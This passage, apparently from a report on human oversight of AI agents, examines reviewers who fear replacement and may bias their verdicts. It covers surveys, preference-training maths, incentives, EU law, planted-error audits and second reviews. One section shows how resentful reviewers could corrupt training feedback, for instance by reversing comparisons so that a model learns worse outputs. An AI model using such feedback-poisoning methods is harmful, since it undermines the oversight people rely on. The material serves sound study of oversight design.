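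The sample in Writer's *AI adoption in the enterprise* (2026) is fairly relevant to oversight in that about a third of the respondents, including executives, worked in finance or human resources, the two fields that Wiles and colleagues studied. But the survey covered only employees who already used generative AI at work, so it left out anyone who had refused it completely.

Its results also suggest that rejecting AI work could put a reviewer's job at risk. Among the executives, 60% planned to lay off employees who can't or won't use AI, and 77% said people who refuse to become proficient won't be considered for promotion. A clerk who rejects many sound drafts might keep the agent's trial from succeeding but get a reputation for resisting AI, so Δ could be negative for her.

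### Other surveys of resistance

In other surveys, the share of resisters depends heavily on the definition. Fortune (2026) reported in April that roughly eight in ten enterprise workers were avoiding or rejecting AI, but this included the 33% who hadn't used it at all. In a June survey of 1,005 US workers by the company Software Finder, which Fortune covered in July, half said they were actively resisting new AI tools, and 45% gave fear of becoming replaceable as their reason for holding back. Thirteen percent had pretended to use an AI tool while doing the task by hand. If their managers believed them, this would make AI look better than it is, so resistance can distort a firm's evidence in either direction.

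Withholding knowledge may be more common than falsifying results. Workplace Journal's *AI job fears driving knowledge hoarding in workplaces, report finds* (2025) describes a survey by the consultancy Adaptavist of 4,000 knowledge workers in four countries. In the survey, 35% said they were holding back knowledge to protect their jobs, and 38% were reluctant to train others in what they themselves do well. The second result suggests that some of this withholding is ordinary rivalry between colleagues.

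*Understanding knowledge hiding under technological turbulence caused by artificial intelligence and robotics* describes knowledge hiding as mainly a strategy to make automation fail. The study used a statistical model of survey answers, which can show that people who see AI as a threat also hide more knowledge, but not that they hide it to sabotage the technology. A worker who thinks his job is at risk may instead want to remain the only person who knows how to do it.

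In Human Resources Director's *Staff sabotaging AI rollouts over job security fears* (2026), a manager at Telus Health says the company's research has found "a significant number" of saboteurs. He blames employers who tell their staff that AI will take their jobs. The article gives no figure, so it adds little to the other surveys.

### Training a replacement

Some workers already know they are helping to build the system that may replace them. Cullen and colleagues describe AI firms that ask for recordings of a company's best customer-service agents so that a model can copy how they solve problems. The HR Digest reports that the software company Vercel had professionals observe its employees, trained AI tools on what they learned, and replaced a team of ten with AI and one worker. The other nine may have stayed at the company, but a team that had seen this happen elsewhere would have reason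 to worry when the observers arrived.

People sometimes choose this work. Axios' *New gig alert* (2025) describes training AI as an increasingly lucrative side job, even for people whose own work the AI might one day take over. These trainers are paid to be accurate and may have no connection with the firms that will use the AI. One trainer among thousands can also do little to delay it, so under the misreporting model she has almost no reason to cheat.

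An engineer at a Microsoft vendor was in a much worse position. In a post that *Algorithmic anxiety* quotes, he complains that his team must "keep 'training' this AI until our last day", at the end of the year. Misreporting wouldn't save his job, because the firm had already decided to end it. On a strict reading of the model, Δ is zero and he should give accurate feedback for even a small reward. But the penalty is also much weaker, since a firm can't easily threaten to dismiss someone who is already leaving, and he has a grievance that the model leaves out. If such workers give bad feedback, resentment or indifference is a more likely cause than strategy.

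Another post in the study comes from a data scientist whose boss preferred Copilot's choice of statistical method to his. He argued that Copilot's method would be slow and give worse results. A few weeks later, the company laid off the whole data team. The study's posts are anonymous and became popular online, so they are probably more dramatic than most people's experience.

A consultant who trains South African companies to use AI told TechCentral about a quieter response. At firms with ruthless leaders, he said, employees "don't want to show that AI is so useful". If a task that used to take two days now takes 20 minutes, they may prefer their manager not to know. A reviewer could do the same by reporting that the agent's drafts need hours of checking when she finishes in minutes. Her approvals and rejections would all be correct, so an audit of them would find nothing wrong.

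### Biased reviews as training data

Reviewers' decisions can still affect the AI after the reviewers lose their jobs, because developers may use those decisions to train the next version. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) warns of a possible feedback loop in which long use of AI weakens people's attention and skills, their oversight gets worse, and training on their feedback reinforces the problem. The warning concerns fatigue and lost skill, not resentment, but a resentful reviewer's decisions could enter the training data in the same way. How much damage they did would depend on the kind of judgement the developers collect.

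Developers often show a reviewer two AI outputs and ask which is better. They then fit a model that gives each output a score r, usually on the assumption that the chance of preferring output A to output B depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

A reviewer who dislikes AI might mark every output down by the same amount, k. Her comparison of outputs A and B then depends on (r_A − k) − (r_B − k), which is still r_A − r_B. The penalty cancels, so her dislike has no effect on what the AI learns. It wouldn't cancel if one of the two outputs came from a person, because she would penalize only the AI's output.

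It also doesn't cancel if she accepts or rejects one output at a time, since nothing is there to offset it:

P(accepted) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r − k))

With k = 1, a draft that a fair reviewer would accept 80% of the time gets through only about 60% of the time. The AI's drafts may still be ranked correctly, because the penalty lowers all of their scores equally. But if the developers train the agent to pass a case to a person whenever it expects less than a 70% chance of acceptance, it would hand over drafts that were good enough to send, and the clerks would have more work. The bias could also make the agent look weak at budgets, if threatened reviewers check those while secure ones check its job descriptions.

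Careless answers also weaken comparisons. Suppose attentive reviewers prefer the better of two drafts 80% of the time, but reviewers answer 30% of comparisons at random. The recorded preference for the better draft is 0.7 × 80% + 0.3 × 50%, or 71%. The better draft still wins, but the gap between the two scores shrinks by about a third, and developers need roughly twice as many comparisons to be equally sure which draft is better. If reviewers deliberately reversed their honest answers in those 30% of comparisons, the recorded preference would fall to 62%.

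A resentful reviewer's penalty may not be constant, either. In the envelope experiment, students whose ratings affected the prize deducted the most from the rivals who were furthest ahead. A reviewer who did this to an AI would mark its best drafts down more than its mediocre ones, so the penalty would no longer cancel when two drafts are compared. If the penalty removed half of the better draft's lead, a reviewer who would otherwise choose that draft 80% of the time would choose it 67% of the time. If it removed more than the whole lead, the AI would learn to produce the worse draft.

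Deliberately reversed answers would have the same result only if they made up more than half of the comparisons. That is unlikely among thousands of paid trainers who don't know each other. But if a firm adapted its agent using comparisons from three invoice clerks who all expected to lose their jobs to it, two clerks reversing their answers would be enough.

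## Changing what reviewers stand to gain or lose

A firm can try to prevent this kind of sabotage by changing how the AI's success affects its reviewers. Nobody seems to have tested this on reviewers who feared for their jobs, so the evidence comes from factory workers, managers and tutors in other situations.

### Job guarantees and shared gains

A job guarantee addresses job insecurity and the dishonest rejections that insecurity may cause. In the misreporting model, it lowers W, the amount a reviewer would lose if the AI replaced her. A false rejection is worth $60 to the clerk whose job is worth $60,000, and it costs her $25 on average when the firm audits 10% of decisions. She no longer gains by lying once the firm promises to cover more than $35,000 of her loss, through severance pay or another post.

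Paying too much can reverse the bias. With $100,000 in severance, the same clerk would be $40,000 better off if the agent replaced her, so she would have a reason to approve its bad drafts. The firm rarely knows what a job is worth to each clerk, but the payment doesn't have to be exact. Suppose a false approval affects her chance of being replaced as much as a false rejection does, and also costs her $25. A $40,000 payment would then be enough to keep her honest, and would also work for a colleague who would lose only $20,000 without it. If replaced, she would still lose $20,000 and the colleague would gain $20,000, so a lie would be worth only $20 to either of them. Promising this payment to ten clerks would cost the firm $400,000 if the agent replaced all of them, and nothing if it replaced none.

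A study of soccer-ball makers in Sialkot, Pakistan, provides some evidence that a payment can change how workers treat a technology that threatens their income. In *Organizational Barriers to Technology Adoption*, Atkin, Chaudhry and colleagues (2017) describe a cutting technology they invented to waste less raw material. They gave it to a random group of firms, nearly all of which stood to gain from it, but few had adopted it after 15 months. The researchers suspected that the firms' workers were part of the reason. Firms typically paid cutters and printers by the piece, so these workers gained nothing from reducing waste, and the technology slowed them down at first.

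In a second experiment, Atkin and colleagues offered one cutter and one printer per firm about a month's earnings if they showed the owner that they could use the technology competently. The offer significantly increased adoption. It was a single payment, not a share of the firm's savings, though *Organizational Barriers to Adoption of New Technology* (2015), a summary by the US National Bureau of Economic Research, presents the result as evidence for sharing production gains with workers.

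A clerk who receives a share of the savings from the invoice agent has a reason to approve its bad drafts, but one paid a fixed amount for testing it properly does not. The cutters feared slower work, not dismissal, and a month's pay would hardly compensate someone for losing a career. Atkin and colleagues measured whether firms adopted the technology, not whether workers judged it accurately.

A guarantee also does little for someone who mainly fears losing status. The controller with a permanent contract already has a safe job, and a promise that she'll keep it won't protect her reputation for spotting bad budgets.

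### Keeping verdicts away from staffing decisions

A firm could instead promise not to use reviewers' rejection rates when deciding how many reviewers to keep. This promise addresses rivalry that the firm has created. In the model, it lowers Δ, the effect of one false rejection on the reviewer's risk of replacement.

In the envelope experiment, students marked their rivals down about half as much when the ratings couldn't affect the prize. Separating reviewers' verdicts from their rewards may therefore remove much of the strategic bias but leave any emotional reaction in place.

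The firm would lose a cheap source of evidence about whether it still needs reviewers, and would have to pay people outside the team to test the agent separately. It also can't keep the verdicts from everyone, because somebody has to repair the agent when it fails. It could show them to the engineers but not to the managers who set staffing levels, though in a small firm the same person may do both jobs.

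Reviewers might not believe the promise either. They can't check what a manager looks at, and even without a spreadsheet a manager can notice that the clerks hardly ever reject anything. Fixing the number of posts before the trial starts, for say 18 months, would be more convincing, though the firm might end up paying clerks it doesn't need. Any such rule should also cover speed targets. Gaube and colleagues warn that productivity targets can reward people for accepting AI outputs quickly instead of examining them.

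### Reviewers whose own work is not at stake

Choosing reviewers whom the AI can't replace would address job insecurity, status threat and rivalry together. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* distinguishes two groups who usually do the overseeing: subject experts and oversight specialists trained to detect AI failures. A specialist who checks agents in several departments has less to fear from any one agent, although AI might eventually take over the checking too.

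The experiments on human rivals offer little evidence that neutral judges are more accurate, because the researchers treated the neutral judge's assessment, such as the letter carrier's assessment of the envelopes, as the correct one. The letter carrier was also an expert on whether mail is deliverable, whereas a firm that excludes everyone whose work is at stake may have few experts left to act as reviewers.

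The 100-document example shows how much could be lost this way. Suppose an outsider has nothing at stake, but her d' is only 1.4, compared with 2.12 for the baseline expert. The table gives the total loss from each reviewer's mistakes, counting one needless rejection as 1. It assumes that the outsider, unlike the experts, always chooses the best cut-off for her ability.

| Reviewer | Missed flaw costs 1 | Missed flaw costs 4 | Missed flaw costs 10 |
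|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline expert | 12 | 24 | 48 |
| Harsh expert | 18 | 24 | 36 |
| Expert who rejects one document in ten unread | 19 | 30 | 51 |
| Outsider with less expertise | 16 | 39 | 56 |

The outsider outperforms the two biased experts only when a missed flaw is about as harmful as a needless rejection. When it is four times as harmful, her mistakes do more harm than those of an expert who rejects a tenth of the work out of spite. The result depends on how much expertise the firm loses. A well-trained outsider with a d' of 2 would come close to the baseline expert.

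A firm could choose expert reviewers who have less at stake, such as a controller borrowed from an office that isn't getting the agent, or one who has recently retired. It could also consider what reviewers are known for. If Garcia and colleagues are right that people hold back those who might surpass them at their own strengths, a controller known for negotiating with suppliers might judge an agent's budgets more fairly than one known for budgeting.

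### What EU law requires of overseers

The European Union's AI Act has two main provisions on the people who oversee high-risk systems. The European Commission's *Article 14*, an official copy of the amended text, requires providers to design these systems so that overseers can understand their capacities and limitations, interpret and override their output, and stop the system. Providers must also enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias. The article doesn't mention the opposite tendency to reject sound output.

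The European Commission's *Article 26* requires organisations that use high-risk AI systems to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority" and to give them the necessary support. Employers must also inform workers and their representatives before using such a system on them at work.

Neither article addresses conflicts of interest. A clerk could lawfully oversee the system that may replace her if she had the required competence, training, authority and support. The text doesn't say that "support" includes protection from losing her job over an honest verdict, though someone might argue that it does, and it leaves organisations free to decide how to use their own resources. Article 14 requires at least two people to verify a remote biometric identification separately before anyone acts on it, with possible exceptions for police, migration and asylum work,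 but it doesn't require either of them to have no stake in the result.

These provisions don't apply yet. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), they start on 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III and on 2 August 2028 for the regulated products covered by Annex I. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, attributes the delay partly to late technical standards. Systems already in use before those dates will generally come under the rules only if their design changes significantly, though providers and public authorities must make systems intended for the authorities' use comply by 2 August 2030. The invoice agent probably wouldn't count as high-risk.

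### The case for keeping hostile reviewers

A firm that removes reviewers who resent AI may also remove the people most willing to look for mistakes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people worked on an annotation task with suggestions labelled as coming from an AI. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions if they had a more favourable attitude to AI, or if a correction took extra effort. Researchers can't assign attitudes at random, so the participants who liked AI may have differed from the others in other ways. Those with a low opinion of AI also weren't necessarily hostile to it or afraid of losing their jobs.

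In the 100-document example, harshness is worthwhile if a missed flaw does more than four times as much harm as a false rejection. That could easily be true of invoices, since paying a fraudster $50,000 is far worse than having a colleague spend ten minutes rechecking a genuine bill.

Harshness is harder to justify as the AI improves. If only 5 documents in 100 are flawed, then in every 200 documents the harsh reviewer catches one more flaw than the baseline reviewer and wrongly rejects 19 more sound documents. Harshness would then be worthwhile only if a missed flaw did more than 19 times as much harm as a false rejection.

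The argument also assumes that hostility makes a reviewer stricter without making her worse at telling sound work from flawed work. The expert who rejects documents unread does worse than the baseline expert at all three costs in the table. A hostile reviewer who expects the firm to blame the AI might let serious errors through. And a reviewer who dislikes AI may still defer to it, as the Greek teachers who distrusted AI did when it gave harsh marks.

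A hostile expert is therefore worth keeping where missed errors have serious consequences and her record shows that she catches more of them. Frightening reviewers to get this benefit would be a mistake. Among the engineers Yam and colleagues studied, insecurity was associated with burnout, and a burnt-out reviewer may not stay vigilant for long.

### Naming a responsible person and calling the AI a tool

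If reviewers check carelessly because they feel the work belongs to the AI, a different remedy may be for the firm to make one named person responsible for each agent. The experiment by Wiles and colleagues supports this indirectly, since the managers who caught fewer errors when the AI was labeled an employee also tended to assign themselves less responsibility.

Gaube and colleagues found a related risk when they used their framework to document the oversight of a hiring system. The system had two formally designated overseers, and each might have left problems to the other. The researchers recommend clearer roles and accountability. They identified the risk by filling in a template, so the case doesn't show that either overseer missed anything. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that the strength of automation bias appears to vary with accountability, among other factors.

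Accountability may make a reviewer harsher if an AI agent threatens his job. An invoice clerk named as accountable for the agent's work may lose his job if it succeeds and take the blame if it fails. Rejecting anything doubtful protects him from both. He also cannot read every draft if the agent produces a thousand a week. Naming him without giving him enough time, or the authority to stop the agent, mainly gives the firm someone to blame. It may be better to name a manager whose own job is safe and have the clerk report to her.

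Calling the agent a tool instead of a colleague takes almost no effort, and it might reduce status threat because people compare themselves less with machines than with other people. In the experiment by Wiles and colleagues, though, the label made a difference only in firms that already listed AI on their org charts.

Some reviewers would prefer an AI that is more like a colleague. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* describes workshops in which people who had checked an AI's grading sketched the software they would like to use. One group gave the AI a human-like name and appearance, and another made it a penguin that dances or smiles at good answers. Participants hoped to discuss grades and share responsibility with it. The researchers caution that a human-like AI may help overseers feel connected but could increase bias. Sharing responsibility is a particular concern, because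 reviewers who hand some of it to the AI may check less. But calling the AI a tool instead won't reassure clerks who know the firm bought it to replace them.

### Giving reviewers influence over the system

Workers complained about AI partly because they felt others had imposed it on them. Letting reviewers change how a system works addresses this loss of control and may also reduce distrust that comes from not understanding the system.

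UNSW Business School's *What's behind the hidden manager bias risk in AI performance reviews?* describes an experiment by Lin, Cheng and Humphreys with 242 experienced managers. Each evaluated an imaginary employee with the help of an algorithm that scored customer relationships. The researchers randomly varied whether the algorithm recommended a high or low rating. They also varied whether managers could adjust the final score, the weights the algorithm gave to different parts of the customer feedback, or nothing.

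About 60% of managers used the algorithm when it recommended a high rating, but only about 42% did when it recommended a low one. Letting managers adjust the final score did not make them more willing to use a low rating, but letting them adjust the weights raised use of low ratings to 63%, which closed the gap. Neither option changed their use of high ratings.

The researchers attribute the increase to managers' feeling that they understood how the algorithm reached its conclusions. Neither the time managers spent experimenting with it nor their general sense of autonomy explained the increase. This is a little surprising, because the managers' reluctance was linked to concern about their relationship with the employee, not to a belief that the algorithm was flawed. Perhaps people look harder for faults in a conclusion they dislike, and understanding the calculation leaves them fewer questions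 to raise. Threatened reviewers may look for faults in the same way, so the same remedy could work for them.

The experiment is limited as evidence about oversight. It measured whether managers used a rating, not whether the rating was right, so the same approach might make reviewers more likely to accept wrong answers. A manager who can change the weights may also be able to choose ones that give a more favorable score. If the six groups were about equal in size, each had around 40 managers, and the rise from 42% to 63% represents about eight people. The algorithm also rated someone else and posed no threat to the managers' own jobs.

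Giving reviewers influence over the system is riskier when they have something at stake. A badly chosen weight can affect thousands of drafts, while a false rejection affects only one. The firm could let reviewers propose changes and have someone else test them on old cases first. Reviewers would keep much of the opportunity to understand the system, but they may end up angrier than before if the firm turns down most of their proposals.

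### Oversight as a job

Even a reviewer with a safe job and some influence may find checking AI work dull or pointless. Two studies examined what this checking is like and how better software might improve it.

*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* reports four workshops in 2025 with 12 students and researchers in psychology and computer science, who had all graded student work before. They had 20 minutes to check an AI's marks on two exercises with 41 answers each, which left less than 15 seconds per answer. Most began by grading every answer themselves and comparing their marks with the AI's. They found this inefficient, and some reported feeling frustrated, stressed, bored or useless.

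One group felt responsible for possible errors because its members thought students deserved to have a person assess their work. One member felt bad about taking points away from students. Another, who argued that a person, not the AI, had to answer for the grade, enjoyed the work more than the rest of the group because it meant looking for students who might fail because of an AI error. This suggests that giving reviewers a purpose they care about could make the work more satisfying, but it might also make them less interested in errors in the students' favour.

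The participants then sketched better versions of the software on paper. Two groups dropped the button for accepting each test because it encouraged people to grade everything again. They also wanted information about where the AI was least certain, ways to sort the tests, and contact with other reviewers. The study recorded experiences and ideas but did not test whether the designs helped people catch more errors.

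In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) tried such changes in a real job. For three months they followed eight tutors on a university statistics course, where 159 students used an AI learning assistant. Besides teaching and grading, each tutor had to review at least five anonymised conversations a week and comment on how the assistant should have behaved. The researchers attended weekly meetings, ran two workshops and gave the tutors four questionnaires.

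In the first workshop, tutors described the work as "boring" and "tedious", and most didn't know whether their comments had any effect. One said it "didn't feel like it was the job of a tutor", because tutors were there to help students. In week 9, the researchers introduced six changes.

| Change | What tutors could do or see | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation filter | Choose which conversations to review | Tutors valued the control and found the work less monotonous |
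| Peer sharing | Show conversations to other tutors | It created a sense of community |
| Feedback inbox | Receive comments on their reviews | Tutors valued it but wanted comments more often |
| Change in the AI's behaviour | See the assistant follow instructions based on their earlier comments | It made the purpose clearer, but happened only once |
| Student messaging | Write to the student concerned | Some tutors used it for more direct corrections |
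| Save for later | Set conversations aside | Tutors used it little, partly to discuss cases with colleagues |

After the changes, seven of the eight tutors gave higher ratings for mastery, which covered how well they understood the task and their effect on it, and the other tutor's rating stayed the same. But seven rated the work's connection to other people the same as before or lower, even though they had praised the sharing feature. They also found the workload slightly less tolerable, perhaps because the end of term was busy. The study had only eight tutors, no comparison group and about three weeks of the new software, so it can't establish what caused these differences in ratings.

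The tutors still doubted that their comments mattered. Faas and colleagues conclude that better software can't make up for this if reviewers' corrections don't affect what the AI does next. A firm would have to update the AI regularly and show reviewers which of their corrections it had used. But if a reviewer expects the AI to replace her, each update would remind her that she is helping to train it.

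The tutors also disagreed about how the assistant should behave, and one realised they had judged the same behaviour differently in different conversations. Software can reveal such disagreements, but someone in charge has to decide what counts as an error, because otherwise a firm can't tell whether a reviewer rejected something out of resentment or an honest difference of opinion.

Neither study measured how many errors reviewers caught or whether they resented the AI, and no one was expected to lose their job because of it. The tutors were frustrated because the task was dull and had little visible effect, and a job guarantee would not have changed that.

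## Review procedures that expose or cancel bias

A firm rarely knows whether a reviewer is bored, frightened or resentful, but it can organise reviews so that bias shows up in the results or affects them less. Exam boards and airports already use several of the procedures below, but their reviewers did not expect to lose their jobs to what they were checking.

| Procedure | What it can detect | What it can correct |
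|---|---|---|
| Hiding whether an AI or a person did the work | Nothing | Source bias |
| Planting items with known answers | Severity and poor discrimination | Some poor discrimination, if reviewers start to look harder |
| Showing the same item to different reviewers under different labels | Source bias | Nothing |
| Adding a second reviewer | Disagreement, which any of the three faults can cause | Part of each fault, if the reviewers don't share it |
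| Adjusting scores statistically | Consistent severity | Consistent severity |
| Testing whether scores serve the reviewer's interests | Strategic severity in a group | Nothing |

### Hiding the source

A firm whose staff still draft some of its documents can mix their drafts with the AI's, put them all in the same format and remove the labels. A reviewer who can't tell which drafts are the AI's can't hold them to a different standard, though she can still be harsh or careless with all of them. Examiners in England similarly don't know which student or school a script came from, according to *How GCSE and A Level marking works* (2026), a guide by the exam regulator, Ofqual.

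Hiding the source of a draft is less effective the more often reviewers can guess it from the style. Suppose a clerk rejects 20% of the sound drafts she believes are the AI agent's and 10% of those she believes are a colleague's. If she guesses the source correctly 80% of the time, she will reject 18% of the agent's sound drafts and 12% of her colleagues', so hiding the source only reduces the gap from 10 percentage points to 6.

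Hiding whether an AI did the work also takes useful information away from reviewers. In the workshops reported in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, people checking an AI's grading wanted to focus on the tests where they expected it to do worst, such as those with unique answers or with zero or full marks. They couldn't have done this without knowing that an AI had graded the tests.

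Losing this information may do only modest harm. In the earlier example, a reviewer's firm finds errors in 10% of human drafts and 30% of AI drafts. If she checks equal numbers of each without labels, she has to use one cut-off for both, and her mistakes cost the firm about 8% more than if she used the best cut-off for each source. Hiding the source is worthwhile if her bias would cost more than that. But the 8% doesn't include what the firm loses when she no longer knows where in a long budget to look. For high-risk systems, blind review may also be hard to reconcile with the AI Act, under which overseers are expected to understand the system's limitations.

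Reviewers might also object to blind review because a shared queue lets the firm directly compare the rejection rates of human and AI drafts. The clerks may see this as a contest for their jobs, which would give them a stronger motive to work out which drafts are the agent's.

### Planting items with known answers

A firm can't rely on its reviewers to report how well they check. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with an AI agent that sometimes produced defects with no visible sign of failure. When participants missed these defects, they were often still highly confident.

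Planted errors give a better measure. *Known Good, Known Bad* (2026) describes making one by establishing the correct answer independently, keeping a verified copy, and introducing a single known change. For example, someone outside the invoice team might verify a packet, save a copy, and alter one digit of the order number. The share of altered packets that a clerk rejects estimates her H, and the share of unaltered verified packets that she rejects estimates her F. The firm must remove the altered packets before anyone pays them.

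The number of items depends on how precise the estimate has to be. To place H within a margin m at 95% confidence, the firm needs about this many flawed items:

n = 1.96² × H(1 − H) / m²

Estimating an H near 0.80 with a margin of 10 percentage points takes 62 planted errors, and estimating an F near 0.10 with the same margin takes about 35 sound items. A clerk who checks 100 invoices a day, 5% of them with planted errors, would see 62 planted errors in two and a half weeks. A controller who checks ten budgets a week would need more than two years at the same 5% rate, and the firm would probably have replaced the agent by then.

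Comparing reviewers takes even more items. The firm would need about 200 flawed items per reviewer to have an 80% chance of distinguishing the baseline reviewer's H of 0.80 from the harsh reviewer's 0.90.

### Planted threats at airports

Airports have the most experience with this method. Their software inserts stored X-ray images of bombs, guns and knives into images of passengers' bags, usually 1% to 4% of them, and tells screeners at once whether they caught a planted threat. Schwaninger and Wales, in *One year later*, trace the principle to proposals from the 1960s for radar monitors and industrial inspectors.

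In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed about 1.2 million planted threats shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. They estimated the reliability of the scores, meaning the share of the variation in screeners' scores that reflects real differences in ability. A reliability of 0.7, enough for a rough indication, required an average of 125 planted threats per screener. A reliability of 0.9, which is preferable when a score affects someone's job, required 481. In the last half-year, reaching 0.9 would have required 728 planted threats per screener, and no screener saw that many.

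Screeners' scores on planted threats predicted how well they found real objects. The airport also ran nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which someone tried to smuggle a prohibited item through security. Screeners caught 79% of these items. A screener whose score was one standard deviation higher had almost 50% higher odds of passing a covert test.

Screeners caught a larger share of the planted threats than of the smuggled items, so a score of 90% doesn't mean that someone would find 90% of real bombs. The average score also rose over the four years, perhaps because screeners improved or because they came to recognise the stored images. As more screeners approached a perfect score, the test became less useful for comparing them, so Buser and colleagues recommend replacing easy images when the average nears 90%.

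The airport's system also didn't record false alarms in a usable form, and this weakness matters more for resentful reviewers. Screeners also reject bags for ordinary reasons, such as too much liquid, so Buser and colleagues could estimate H but not F, and couldn't calculate d' or c. A screener who sent every bag for a manual search would have had a perfect score.

Planted items can also look fake. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), 51 screeners rated 600 planted images, and about a third showed a visible flaw or an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The practical effect seems to be small. *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2025) estimates that threats lying at an odd angle to the other objects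 were 6.5 percentage points easier to catch. Without this flaw, the overall miss rate at the airport studied would have risen only from 11.7% to 12.8%. A reviewer with a motive to cheat could gain much more from such clues, since she could catch every planted error and treat the rest of the agent's work as she liked.

Planted items may improve checking as well as measure it. People miss more targets when targets are rare, which is a problem for anyone overseeing an AI that makes few errors. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) had 102 students search for a letter T among Ls, when only 10% of the displays contained a T. Adding 50 trials with feedback, many or all of which contained a T, helped students find more of the rare Ts in the ordinary trials without raising false alarms. When the students had to look for two different letters,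 the benefit depended on how often each letter appeared in the added trials. If a firm plants only wrong order numbers, its reviewers may therefore get better at finding those but not at noticing an invented supplier.

### Reactions to being tested

Most examiners seem to tolerate being checked with planted scripts. Exam boards that mark on screen mix in scripts whose marks senior examiners have already agreed. These made up about 5% of each examiner's work at most boards in 2013, according to Ofqual's *Description of the Marking Process Used in External Exams in General Qualifications* (2014), and three boards automatically suspended anyone who failed too many. In a survey of 10,204 examiners for Ofqual's *Review of Quality of Marking in Exams* (2014), only 4% found passing the quality checks a significant pressure, and 29% felt no pressure from them. The survey probably missed people who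 disliked the checks and left. Many examiners also have another income from teaching, and none was marking the work of a rival.

Airport staff have been less accepting. *Airport security contradictions* (Bassetti, 2018), a two-year study of security work at an Italian airport, describes how a change to the planted-threat system had unforeseen effects that may increase workers' resistance.

Companies that send their own staff fake phishing emails have had similar problems. *Cyber Security Behaviour In Organisations* (2020) says that some employees are angry at their employer for deceiving them, and that reprimands can damage trust. *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024) warns that people who dislike the tests may boycott them by making mistakes on purpose. A clerk who already believes the firm wants to get rid of her might well see a planted error as a trap.

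Removing all consequences is also risky. In *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026), employees who clicked on a fake phishing link saw a friendly training page and faced no penalty. The tests seemed to reinforce the habit of clicking unless the training was vivid and told people exactly what to do next. Openness may help more. *A Study of Different Awareness Campaigns in a Company* (2023) reports that the expected objections did not arise at a company that was open about its tests and how it evaluated them, though the second test went to only 83 people. A firm could tell its reviewers roughly how many planted items to expect and what happens after a poor score, and show them each item they missed.

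### Matched copies

A firm can measure source bias experimentally by giving two reviewers the same verified draft, labelled as the agent's for one and as a colleague's for the other. Each reviewer should receive a random mixture of labels, because otherwise a strict reviewer who got most of the AI-labelled copies would make the whole team look biased. *On Testing for Biases in Peer Review* (2019) uses simulations to examine how reviewers' leniency can interfere with tests for bias.

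If the team wrongly rejects 20% of sound drafts under the AI label and 10% under the human label, the firm needs about 200 judgements of sound drafts under each label to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Ten clerks could provide these by judging 40 sound drafts each. Measuring one clerk's bias as precisely would take 400 judgements from her alone, so the method works better for teams than for individuals. It also doesn't show whether the bias comes from hostility or from a reasonable expectation that the agent makes more mistakes.

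In most pairs, at least one label is false. On live work, a false label could do harm, because a clerk who thinks a colleague wrote the agent's draft may not look for the mistakes the agent usually makes. Using copies of old, settled cases avoids that danger but still deceives the clerks.

A firm can also reduce the deception. It could show half of the reviewers the agent's drafts with their true label and the other half the same drafts with no label, which measures the effect of the AI label without giving anyone false information. On simple forms, a clerk and the agent will sometimes independently produce the same result, so both labels are true. Or the firm could announce that some labels will be wrong for the next three months, though reviewers might then pay less attention to labels and appear less biased than they normally are. Secret mislabelling seems a poor choice in a team that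 already distrusts management, because clerks who found out would have a new grievance and a good reason to doubt later labels.

### Second reviewers

Suppose two reviewers separately check the 100 documents in the original example, and a third decides whenever they disagree. If all three are as accurate as the baseline reviewer, together they would catch about 18 of the 20 flawed documents instead of 16, and wrongly reject about 2 of the 80 sound ones instead of 8. The firm would need about 221 reviews instead of 100.

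This assumes that the reviewers make their mistakes independently. A well-hidden error may fool all of them, and three clerks who fear the same agent may all reject the same sound drafts. At least one reviewer should therefore come from outside the threatened team. Becker and colleagues note that experiments on having two people search for rare targets have had mixed results. The first reviewer may also read less carefully if she knows someone else will check, and the managers who asked for more review of ALEX-3's drafts had caught fewer errors themselves.

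The second reviewer shouldn't see the first verdict. *ML Researchers Support Openness in Peer Review* (2025) describes evidence that reviewers judge a scientific paper more harshly, on average, when they know that another conference has rejected it. A resentful clerk's rejection of an AI coworker's work could influence the second reviewer in the same way.

Few organisations can review everything twice. *Agreement between outcomes from different double marking models* notes that exam boards struggle to find enough examiners to mark scripts even once. In some of the more subjective subjects, two of the boards Ofqual described in 2014 had a second examiner mark only about 5% to 10% of items, and a senior examiner settled disagreements.

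A firm that samples decisions this way should include approvals as well as rejections. If it rechecks only rejections, a clerk can avoid scrutiny by approving everything. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends auditing a sample of cases where the reviewer agreed with the system, and requiring a written reason for agreement as well as disagreement. Having to do more paperwork to override a wrong answer than to accept it can discourage people from overriding, and requiring a reason either way would also remove that difference.

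Second reviews make comparisons between reviewers fairer because both people judge the same work. A clerk who handles foreign suppliers may reject more packets only because those packets contain more errors. Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Reviewer Scores Are Not Comparable Across Research Areas in ML Peer Review*, found a related problem in data on 50,289 papers submitted to a machine-learning conference. Papers with the same score had different chances of acceptance depending on their topic, and different groups of reviewers had scored each topic. *CABAL* (2026), a simulation of reviewers who collude to promote each other's papers, avoids this problem by comparing the colluders' scores with honest reviewers' scores on the same papers.

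A controller who is proud of her judgement might resent a colleague who can overturn it more than she resents a planted error, while an invoice clerk may be relieved that someone shares the blame.

### Adjusting a severe reviewer's scores

Exam boards adjust the marks of examiners who are consistently severe or lenient, a practice called scaling (Ofqual, 2014). If an examiner marks every script two marks too generously, the board deducts two marks from each. Boards scale marks only when the examiner is consistent. If the marking is erratic, they have someone else re-mark all of that examiner's scripts.

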